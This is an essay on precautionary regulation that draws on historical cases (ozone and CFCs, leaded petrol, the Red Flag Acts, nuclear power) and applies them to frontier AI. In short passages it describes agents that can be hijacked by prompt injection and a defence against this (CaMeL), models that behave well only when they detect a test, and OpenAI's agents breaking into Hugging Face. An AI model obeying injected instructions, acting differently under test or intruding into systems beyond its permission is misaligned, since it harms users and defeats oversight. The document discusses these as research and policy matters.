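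With food irradiation, the loss was a forgone benefit. The FDA approved irradiating wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew the approval for bacon in 1968 because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 a World Health Organization review concluded that food irradiated up to a set dose was safe, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating just 10 percent of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Nobody has fully estimated the loss from the delay, and much of it might have occurred anyway, because shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner add that better hygiene could prevent much of the illness that irradiation would prevent.

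Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 US products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appeared to be irrelevant to humans. In the fourth false alarm, the Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have more corn planted in case a crop disease returned in force. Like the vaccination programme, this was a precaution against a natural threat, so only the saccharin and irradiation cases closely resemble decisions about when to restrict a technology.

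Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can catch overregulation quickly. Officials recognised the swine flu mistake within a year, but took fifteen years to go from withdrawing approval for irradiated bacon to allowing irradiated spices.

### Comparing Europe with the United States

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested the common belief that Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States. If Europe were consistently more cautious, comparing the two might show what caution costs. Earlier studies had mostly compared a few prominent cases, such as genetically modified food, and so few cases could easily give a misleading picture.

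Hammitt and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, removed those from outside Europe and the United States, and merged duplicates, leaving 2,878 different risks. They drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk. A risk scored +1 for the year if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. For example, if Europe had regulated a chemical in 1980 and the United States had matched it in 1990, the chemical would have scored +1 for ten years and 0 for the other twenty-five, an average of about 0.29. A second set of scores gave less weight to judgements the researchers were unsure of.

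The average score across all 100 risks was close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between Europe and the United States. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the change in the weighted score between the first five years and the last five was equivalent to only three risks in a hundred switching sides. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. Another 33 showed no difference in any year, although the researchers had found no information about regulation for 12 of those.

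*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two others, added detailed case studies. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), summarizing the book, describe precaution on both sides of the Atlantic as occasional and selective. Reviewers compared the book with *The Politics of Precaution* by the political scientist David Vogel. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues agreed with Vogel in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that both books help create a research agenda.

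These results make it hard to attribute differences in growth or innovation to a general European preference for precaution. But they don't show how often either side was wrong. Hammitt and colleagues compared the rules that governments announced, but didn't measure how well governments enforced them or whether each rule came before or after the harm appeared. A high score could therefore reflect either foresight or a late but severe reaction.

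### The Red Flag Acts

Britain's Red Flag Acts, the usual example of costly early regulation, were a series of laws on road vehicles that began in 1861. The best known, the Locomotive Act of 1865, required at least three people to operate a self-propelled vehicle. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards in front with a red flag to warn riders and drivers of horses. The act also limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, with fines of up to £10.

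Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, some of which weighed twelve to fourteen tons. One member described machines nine feet wide travelling along roads twelve feet wide, and others feared that the engines would frighten horses. But one member thought a limit of ten miles an hour in London would obstruct traffic less than a limit of two. Horse-carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, also lobbied for strict limits.

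The law applied to vehicles moved by steam "or any other than animal power", so it also covered the much lighter petrol cars that German engineers introduced in the 1880s. Critics had ridiculed the restrictions since the 1870s, but Parliament did not free cars from them until 1896, when it raised the speed limit to fourteen miles an hour. Many writers have since blamed the Acts for Britain losing its early lead in road vehicles to France, Germany and the United States.

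Britain's Locomotive Acts probably did harm, but it is hard to say how much. The petrol car existed for only about ten of the thirty-one years between the 1865 Act and the 1896 reform, so the Acts can't have held it back for three decades. They may have discouraged British engineers from developing lighter steam vehicles before the petrol car appeared, but nobody can know how many those engineers would have built.

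The Acts are also an odd example of regulating too early, because the harm from traction engines was already visible. Members of Parliament told the House of Commons in 1865 that the engines had caused fatal accidents. The law did, however, come about twenty years before petrol cars. Parliament's mistake was to write a definition so broad that it covered machines not yet invented, and then to leave it in place.

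Critics of California's SB 1047 have compared it to the Acts because its definition of a covered model was also rigid. But its $100 million threshold for training costs would have become outdated in the opposite direction, covering fewer of the intended models as computing became cheaper. The bill also required risk assessments and a means of shutting a model down, which are much lighter burdens than a two-mile-an-hour speed limit.

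### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is a more disputed case, because restricting it may have caused harm. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The risk analyst John Graham argued in 2004 that a de facto moratorium on new plants had followed, and that it left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Air pollution from coal plants kills people even when the plants run normally, and burning coal warms the climate. If fear of nuclear accidents kept coal plants running, precaution may have caused deaths.

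Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that the moratorium was an overreaction. They point out that Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed how much radiation a major accident can release. The probability of an accident was very uncertain when American utilities were making their decisions. A 1975 government study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. For a hundred reactors, that range runs from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years.

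They also dispute that fear caused the decline. By September 1974, utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Utilities ordered only 11 new reactors between 1975 and 1978. High interest rates had made plants expensive to finance, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The price of nuclear electricity then quadrupled in the 1980s.

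This is strong evidence that the accident did not start the decline, but it doesn't show whether precaution made the decline worse. Safety rules can add to construction costs, and Hansen and Tickner don't separate that effect from those of interest rates and weak demand. They also count the high price of nuclear electricity among the concerns that critics overlooked, although a price is not a danger to the public. To judge the effect of precaution fairly, we would need to estimate how many reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules and how much coal those reactors would have replaced. Reluctance to build them probably did some harm through air pollution, but the evidence on either side is too thin to show how much of that harm regulators caused.

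### Applying the counts to AI

Most of the cases in these studies concern chemicals, food, medicine and pollution. A chemical stays the same after it goes on sale, so scientists can keep testing it for decades, as they did with saccharin. AI developers replace their models within months, so evidence about a restricted model may arrive after nobody wants to use it. Restricting a sweetener affects a few products, while a rule that delays a general-purpose model affects everything people might have done with it. The lost benefits could therefore be larger than in most of the historical cases, and harder to trace.

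Neither count weights errors by size. Hansen and Tickner's 28 real risks include both global warming and benzene in bottled water, each counted once. Hammitt and colleagues also gave every risk equal weight, and acknowledge that they couldn't have detected whether one side was stricter about large risks and the other about small ones. For AI, the size of errors matters more than their frequency, because one missed catastrophe or one long worldwide halt could outweigh a hundred smaller mistakes.

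It may also be impossible to tell whether a restriction on AI was a response to a false alarm. The swine flu alarm proved false when winter passed without an epidemic. But if governments restricted AI to prevent a loss of human control and no such loss occurred, supporters would credit the restriction and opponents would say there had never been any danger. The case would probably remain unsettled by Hansen and Tickner's criteria.

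The individual histories are more useful for AI than the totals because they show what made mistaken precautions harmful. The Red Flag Acts lasted for decades and covered technology that Parliament had not foreseen, and the swine flu programme vaccinated 40 million people before anyone knew whether an epidemic was coming. A rule with a narrow trigger and an expiry date would avoid the worst of both mistakes, even if the danger proved imaginary.

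## Whether early action depends on an available substitute

A false alarm does little harm if people have a substitute, meaning a product, design or practice that gives most of the same benefit with less of the risk. When Americans gave up spray deodorants in the 1970s for fear of damaging the ozone layer, they could buy roll-ons, so they would have lost little if the fear had been unfounded.

According to one popular account, industry already had substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so governments agreed to protect it before scientists had proved the danger. If that is correct and also holds for other risks, people who want early action on AI may achieve more by looking for safer designs than by gathering evidence of danger.

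### How a substitute lowers the evidence a regulator needs

Suppose a rule costs society C and fully prevents a harm of size D. If the harm has probability p, the rule's expected benefit is p × D, so the rule is worth having when p is greater than C/D. If D is 1,000 and C is 200, the regulator needs to think the harm is more than 20 percent likely. If a substitute cuts C to 10, a probability above 1 percent is enough.

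The evidence of danger is the same in both cases. Two scientists who put the probability at 3 percent and 30 percent would disagree about the rule that costs 200, but both should support the one that costs 10. A cheap substitute can therefore end a political dispute before scientists agree on the risk. Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that something like this happened with ozone. Congress concentrated on measures that made sense however the uncertainties turned out, so less depended on the latest scientific findings.

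Real substitutes are rarely perfect. If one prevents only half the harm, the threshold in the example doubles to 2 percent. Any danger the substitute brings also counts as part of C. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that Molina and Rowland warned about in 1974, had themselves been a safer substitute. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in 1928 because the earlier refrigerants were toxic or flammable.

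A substitute is not strictly necessary either, because a large enough harm can justify an expensive rule even at a low probability, as in the argument from catastrophe. But the government then has to persuade people to give up 200 now to avoid a loss that will probably never happen, which is much harder than persuading them to give up 10.

### Treaties and the cost of cooperation

When a danger crosses borders, each country can also leave the expense to the others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so countries join and stay only if it suits them. In these models, when many countries share a resource, such treaties achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

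An example published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, shows why. Ten identical countries all benefit from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, but each pays for its own cuts, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. Each country cuts 40 units for a net gain of 3,800 if they all act alone, but 400 units for a net gain of 20,000 if they all act for the common good.

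The ten countries can't sustain that result, because a country that stays outside the treaty benefits from the others' cuts without matching them. If three countries join, each member gains 4,600 and each outsider gains 6,200. A fourth country would gain only 5,600 as a member, so it stays out. The three-country treaty raises the total gain from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would bring 200,000.

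In another version of the model, many countries may sign, but only if full cooperation would add little to what they would do anyway. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) explains that large treaties form when cutting pollution is cheap, which is also when countries have good reason to cut it on their own. A cheap substitute would therefore make a large treaty more likely but also less necessary.

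The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, became the standard example. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) argues that the United States would have gained from making the required cuts even if no other country had. By contrast, prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, predicted that its costs to the United States would far exceed the benefits, and the United States refused to ratify it. Sunstein attributes the different outcomes mainly to these perceived costs and benefits. This is plausible, but two treaties are a small sample, and he acknowledges that Kyoto was also harder to enforce.

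Barrett's model also leaves out two features of the Montreal Protocol. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made free riding expensive. And the model treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed, whereas the cost of replacing CFCs fell after governments required companies to replace them.

### Spray cans before refrigerators

In 1974 the danger of CFCs to the ozone layer was a hypothesis. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, and the American company DuPont was the largest producer. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it argued that governments could safely wait two or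 three years for better science.

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. They accounted for about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, and pump sprays and roll-ons could replace most of them cheaply (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. The boycott was so effective that companies introduced replacements before governments imposed any ban (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*).

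In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger people by affecting the ozone layer. The EPA banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols the following year, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Pielke explains that "nonessential" uses were those with readily available substitutes. A CFC molecule does the same damage whether it comes from a hairspray can or a refrigerator, so evidence of harm could not have been the EPA's reason for treating the two uses differently.

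In 1980 the EPA proposed restricting CFCs in other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that the chemicals would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. The proposal failed. DuPont and other companies formed an alliance to oppose it, the Academy cut its prediction to between 2 and 4 percent, and the new Reagan administration was hostile to regulation in general. Manufacturers estimated that substitutes for these uses would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. In terms of the threshold, D had shrunk and C was high, so a regulator would have needed much more confidence in the hypothesis than in 1978.

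The aerosol ban protected the ozone layer only temporarily. Andersen and colleagues report that total emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals stayed level from 1975 to 1984, because producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronic parts. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987. A rule that covers only the uses with easy substitutes can leave other uses free to grow.

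In 1985 British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, where ozone had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Their report revived the negotiations, although scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were responsible.

DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs, after two of its scientists calculated that continued growth in production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every assumption they tried. Sunstein thinks the reasons for the change "remain unclear", though he suggests public relations and the chance to sell new products. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, put more weight on the commercial motive. CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. But customers would buy the substitutes only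 if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also feared that without an international limit, the United States would impose strict rules that did not bind European competitors.

The higher price of the chemicals made little difference to customers. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold increase in that cost would add $18 to its price. Adapting compressors and factories cost more, but companies could manage it if they had several years.

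In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and use of CFCs over roughly the next decade. A study by the president's economic advisers had helped settle the argument within the US government by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even on industry's own estimate. The government expected ozone depletion to cause more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The size of the expected harm therefore contributed to the treaty, as did the price of substitutes.

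Scientists attributed the ozone hole to CFCs only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. Aircraft measurements soon afterwards strongly supported the link, and in March 1988 a panel set up by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause. It also found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in London in 1990, then tightened the rules and added more chemicals in Copenhagen in 1992.

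### Whether the substitutes were ready in 1987

Sunstein writes that American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" before the treaty, and newspapers have often said that substitutes were readily available. Some evidence supports this. Pielke reports that in 1976 DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, and in 1980 patented a way to make it. European producers suspected that the Americans had secretly finished developing substitutes.

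Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles. She identified 14 molecules that experts considered good candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from a 1988 report on the molecules' effects on health and the atmosphere. She then searched US patents and a large collection of journals for every name of each molecule, since one chemical could have as many as forty. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles mentioning at least one of the molecules. Few dated from before 1987, and the numbers rose sharply afterwards.

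A general boom in chemical research could have produced the same pattern, so Dugoua compared the 14 substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. She started with chemicals that regulators class as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, and chose the 28 whose trends in patent or article counts before 1987 were most similar to those of the substitutes. She then subtracted the later change in this control group from the change among the substitutes.

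By this method, the treaty led to about 21 more patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles increased by more than 500 percent. The effect on patents became statistically significant in 1989 and the effect on articles in 1990, which is about the delay one would expect if companies began the research after the treaty.

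These figures count a patent several times if it mentions several of the molecules, as nearly 40 percent did. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as one group and counted each document once. She compared the total with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other chemicals that closely matched the substitutes' record before the treaty. This gave smaller but still large increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles, which are probably the safer estimates.

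But companies might have made the inventions earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. Dugoua argues that they would then have rushed to patent them before a competitor did once governments had signed, producing a burst of applications within a few months. The monthly figures instead show a gradual rise. She also found that 87 percent of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and that these newcomers accounted for 43 percent of the patents.

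This is good evidence that companies weren't hiding a finished solution, but it doesn't show that they started from nothing. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. Chemists had known some of the molecules since the 1930s, but they still had to learn how to make them cheaply in large quantities, whether they were toxic, and how to adapt existing equipment. In 1987 a substitute was available in the sense that chemists knew where to look, but companies could not yet have filled refrigerators with it on a large scale.

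The increase is better read as the effect of several years of tightening regulation than of the 1987 treaty alone. Dugoua's estimates include the effects of the later amendments and of the national laws that put them into practice, so the treaty's own share is hard to separate. The estimates may also include the effect of the March 1988 findings, which gave companies a separate reason to expect a ban and had no bearing on the control chemicals. Public pressure was probably not the main cause, because Dugoua shows that patents also rose for substitutes with no consumer uses.

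### How the first rules made later ones cheaper

The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different steps. Cheap substitutes explain the aerosol ban well, and the lack of them helps explain the failure of 1980. Cheap substitutes also explain why governments thought a 50 percent cut feasible in 1987, since companies could achieve much of it by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. They don't explain the complete phase-outs. Negotiators failed to agree on a full ban in 1987, but three years later it had become acceptable, partly because a binding rule had given companies a reason to research substitutes.

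Dugoua suggests extending Barrett's model so that the cost of further cuts falls as countries make the first ones. Suppose a pollutant has a 15 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000, so the expected loss is 150. Eliminating half of the pollutant would cost 40 and eliminating the other half another 160, so a full ban would cost 200. That is more than the expected loss, so a government should reject it. But if the first cut prevents half of the harm, it saves 75 and costs only 40. If it also leads to research that lowers the cost of the second cut from 160 to 60, the second cut is worth making too. The government then reaches a full ban at a total cost of 100, without any new evidence of danger.

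This only works if companies expect the government to enforce the first rule. Aerosol bans and consumer pressure in the 1970s led to hardly any patents on the 14 molecules, because pump sprays required no new chemistry. DuPont stopped its research on harder uses as soon as regulation seemed unlikely. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, compared this to the chicken-and-egg problem, because substitutes required regulation, but many people thought regulation required at least the promise of substitutes.

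Governments also left some fairly cheap measures unused for more than a decade. Willi and colleagues calculated that if the whole world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975, using methods they consider feasible at the time, ozone-destroying chlorine over the middle latitudes would have peaked about 20 percent lower and the ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner. A smaller Antarctic hole would still have appeared.

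The scenario probably overestimates how much technology was ready. It includes a 50 percent cut in the CFCs used for insulating foam, which German manufacturers announced only in 1989, and equipment for recycling the gas in car air conditioners, which appeared the same year. Companies developed these in response to the treaty or in anticipation of it. Part of the calculation therefore reflects technology that companies might have developed under earlier rules.

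When a rule exempts uses without a substitute, companies have a reason to say that none exists. The Montreal Protocol allowed exceptions for essential uses with no good alternative. When governments moved to ban methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, American farmers lobbied to extend the exception to cases where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". Jehn, in a blog post on the protocol, reports that this delayed the ban by several years, although farmers eventually replaced the gas fairly easily. An independent body should therefore judge whether a substitute is adequate, and should review its judgement regularly.

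A substitute can also turn out to have its own dangers. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though much less. HFC-134a, another replacement, does not damage it but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce its use as well. The ozone layer is recovering, so the switch was not a mistake. A good substitute also doesn't guarantee early action, as the long history of leaded petrol shows.

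### Substitutes for frontier AI

An AI developer could replace its product with a narrower system, which does one kind of task, or a less autonomous one, which has less freedom to choose its own actions. It could also change its practices and build or release much the same product more safely, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or releasing the product in stages.

A hospital that wants to find tumours in scans doesn't need a model that can also write malicious software, so a narrow system may serve it just as well. But many people use a general model because it can do tasks nobody has built a narrow tool for. There seems to be no good experimental estimate of what society would lose if narrow systems replaced one general model, but the loss would probably be large.

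In at least one setting, researchers have measured how many fewer tasks an AI agent completes when its autonomy is limited. An agent that reads emails or web pages may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues present a system called CaMeL, in which a model must write its plan from the user's request before it sees any outside text. A separate program then carries out the plan and controls where each piece of data may go, so a hidden instruction cannot add new steps. The agent completed 77 percent of a standard set of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the restrictions.

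The restricted agent could not do 7 of every 84 tasks that the unrestricted one could, or about a twelfth. If the only alternative had been to ban such agents, users would have lost all 84. Assuming that the tasks are equally valuable and that both rules prevent the same harm, the probability of harm needed to justify requiring the restricted design is about a twelfth of that needed to justify a ban. The restrictions may reduce performance more in real work than in tests, especially when an agent has to change its plan because of something it reads.

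CaMeL protects users from outside attackers, a much narrower problem than loss of control. It offers no protection against a model that writes a harmful plan itself. Instructions planted by an outsider do not appear to have caused OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so this kind of protection would probably not have stopped them.

Filtering the training data is the most promising change of practice for biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.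 The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

That resistance is especially valuable for models with published weights, since users can remove most other safeguards. Most people seem to lose little usefulness from the filtering, though a virologist would presumably find the filtered model less helpful. On this evidence, C is low enough for a government to consider requiring such filtering even if it thinks an attack is fairly unlikely. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

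Staged release is a substitute for offering a new model to everyone at once. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos is an example, but it had no comparison group, so we can't use it to measure the losses from delaying access. A delay of a few months probably does society little harm, although an excluded company may lose business to a competitor with early access. Staging also only gives the developer time. If the first users discover a serious danger, the developer still has to remove it or withhold the model.

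Some risks have no known substitute of either kind. A model that finds security flaws for a computer system's owner can find the same flaws for an attacker, so removing the dangerous skill also removes the useful one. The developer can limit who uses the model, but that stops working once somebody steals or publishes the weights. Loss of control is a danger with systems that are highly capable and can pursue long tasks without supervision, and these same traits make them commercially attractive. Nobody has shown how to build a system that keeps most of that value and is reliably safe. Less autonomous systems avoid part of the danger, but they are likely to fall further behind in usefulness as unrestricted systems improve.

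The ozone case gives some reason to think that binding rules could produce better substitutes. An AI developer that spends heavily on a safer but less capable design is in much the same position as DuPont in 1981, since its customers can buy the unrestricted product from someone else. A rule binding all the leading developers would remove that disadvantage. Governments could follow the example of 1987 by starting with a requirement that developers can already meet, such as filtering out the most dangerous biological data, and tightening it as methods improve.

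Requiring developers to find a substitute by a deadline is much less promising for preventing loss of control of AI. Chemists in 1987 knew that a good replacement would resemble a CFC in structure but contain less chlorine or none, so they had a short list of molecules to try. They could also measure how much ozone each one would destroy. AI researchers have no comparable list of designs, and a model may behave well in a test only because it has detected that it is being tested. A government could still require developers to pay for the search, but it would have little basis for setting a deadline.

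## Whether the spread of costs and gains decides who acts

American regulators took half a century to act against lead in petrol, although engineers knew of a substitute before the first sale. The companies that sold the lead knew what a ban would cost them, while most of the people who breathed it did not know it was harming them. Political scientists have long argued that this kind of imbalance can do more than evidence of danger to determine which risks governments regulate.

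### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $40 million each and would be worth $1 to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit of $300 million exceeds its total cost of $200 million. But if one company can raise the chance of defeating the rule by 20 percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbyists, it expects to save $8 million, so the spending is worthwhile even if the other four companies contribute nothing. A citizen who could raise the rule's chance of passing by as much would expect to gain 20 cents, and would gain the same if somebody else did the work.

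Large groups can still organise if membership brings a private benefit, as when a trade union offers its members insurance, or if one rich member cares enough to pay for everybody. Otherwise most people wait for others to act. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that won't change how anybody votes. Callander concludes from Olson that opinion polls are a poor guide to what governments will do, and that the weight of the interest groups on each side is a better guide.

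### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at how a policy distributes both its costs and its benefits. Costs or benefits are concentrated when they fall heavily on a few identifiable parties, and diffuse when they are spread thinly over many. The examples in the table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford University handout.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
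|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications rules) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics (federal money for rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare spending) |

Telecommunications rules set one group of companies against another, and both sides can afford lobbyists. When Congress pays to dredge a harbour, the port gains a lot and taxpayers elsewhere barely notice the expense, so ports usually get the money. Welfare spending affects nearly everyone a little, and parties fight over it in elections.

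Closing a tax loophole is harder. The firms that use it will fight to keep it, and the taxpayers who would each gain a few dollars probably won't hear about it. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody, often a politician, journalist or campaigner, has to take up the cause of people who haven't organised.

Preventing a latent harm belongs in the same cell but is even harder. Nobody can name the people a rule against engineered pandemics would save, some of whom may not have been born yet, and if the rule works, they will never learn that they were in danger. Campaigners against a latent risk have only a forecast and the people it convinces, whereas seat belt campaigners could bring injured drivers and bereaved parents to meet legislators, and some of those parents would work for years without pay.

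Governments sometimes act in these conditions. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans before anyone had observed the damage, but consumers had already turned away from them, so the makers had fewer sales to protect.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a form of uneven burning that wastes power and can damage the engine. Midgley's team had also tested alcohol, which prevented knocking too. But a refiner had to add perhaps a tenth of a gallon or more of alcohol to each gallon of petrol, compared with about a teaspoon of the lead compound. General Motors could patent the use of lead but not the use of alcohol. In 1924 it formed a company with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the lead additive.

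In 1922, before leaded petrol first went on sale, scientists at the US Public Health Service warned that it was a danger to the public. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The following spring Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which studied drivers and garage workers for about seven months and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that longer exposure might cause harm and asked the government to continue the research. But for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

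Regulation finally came because of smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust gases sharply, and most of them used catalytic converters to do it. Lead ruins these converters, so the carmakers now had a strong interest in unleaded petrol. They also had little to lose from it, because General Motors had sold its share of the lead business in 1962.

The Environmental Protection Agency issued two rules on lead in petrol in 1973. The first made larger petrol stations sell an unleaded grade to protect catalytic converters. A powerful industry needed this rule, and the fuel went on sale on schedule in 1974. The second made refiners reduce the lead in the rest of their petrol to protect people's health, and mainly benefited city children. It took longer and nearly failed. Lead manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule only in 1976, by five judges to four.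 A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

A substitute therefore seems to help most when an organised group profits from selling it or needs to use it. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, but no company of comparable influence stood to gain from replacing lead with alcohol. Interests do not explain everything, though, because the 1926 committee had little evidence of harm to ordinary drivers. Even an impartial regulator might have hesitated to ban a useful product based on Henderson's forecast, but would have found it much harder to justify leaving the later research to the industry.

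### The race between learning and political power

An industry also becomes harder to regulate as it grows. Callander describes AI regulation as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules would help, and an industry that gains political power in the meantime. Like Gans, he assumes that policymakers learn mainly from seeing AI in use. If so, the industry's growth helps them choose rules but also makes those rules harder to adopt.

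Callander describes the race in words, but a hypothetical example shows how it might go. Suppose a regulator has to observe 100 units of use before it knows what rule to write, and the industry can block any rule once it sells 80 units a year. If sales start at 10 units and double every year, they reach 80 in the fourth year. The regulator has seen only 70 units in the first three years, so the industry can block a rule before the regulator knows what to write. If sales grow by half each year instead, the regulator has seen about 132 units by the end of the fifth year, when annual sales are still only 51, so it can write the rule before the industry can block it. Slower growth lets the regulator learn more before the industry becomes powerful enough to block rules, but people also wait longer for the benefits.

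Callander rejects a general limit on the industry's growth because he thinks it would destroy useful innovation. He notes that political power depends not only on market size but also on how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much the industry can spend, and whether its supporters live where elections are close. His two remedies are meant to stop commercial success from turning into political power.

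One option is to put an independent agency in charge of AI before the industry is strong. In the United States, a later Senate would usually need 60 of its 100 votes to take the agency's powers away. Congress could create a new agency or choose an existing one, and an early choice would stop companies from seeking out the friendliest regulator. Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency, gaining so much influence that the agency serves the companies. The 60-vote rule also makes the agency hard to create, and it offers little protection against a hostile president. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the Trump administration fired Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, a supposedly independent agency.

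The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no firm has every source of political strength. A government might, for example, keep the developers with the most money separate from the companies with many employees and popular products. But officials would have to guess which combinations will become powerful, and that may be no easier than guessing how the technology will develop. Separate firms can also lobby together, as the CFC producers and their customers did in 1980. Callander hopes that companies in a divided industry would instead lobby against each other and reveal useful information about the technology in the process.

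### Where frontier AI fits

A rule that makes developers hold back a dangerous model resembles the tax loophole in Wilson's table. A few companies would bear most of the cost, while the rule would protect unknown people who would otherwise have been harmed by an accident or attack.

Other people would also lose from a rule, but less than developers would. Users would wait longer for better tools, and people with AI shares in their pension funds might earn a little less. National-security officials would worry about falling behind China. Few of these people have enough at stake to organise against a rule, but they give developers many sympathetic allies.

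Support and opposition also depend on the rule. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers send it regular reports, the expense was so small that no affected company opposed the basic idea. Compulsory audits would cost more, but they would also create a concentrated benefit for auditing firms, which would then have a reason to defend the rule, much as carmakers had a reason to defend unleaded petrol. Auditing firms might also defend audits that had stopped being useful.

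### What AI companies spend on politics

American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. For July to September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each amount was a record for the company. The three amounts add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group calculated $7.5 million, and Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so any total is approximate.

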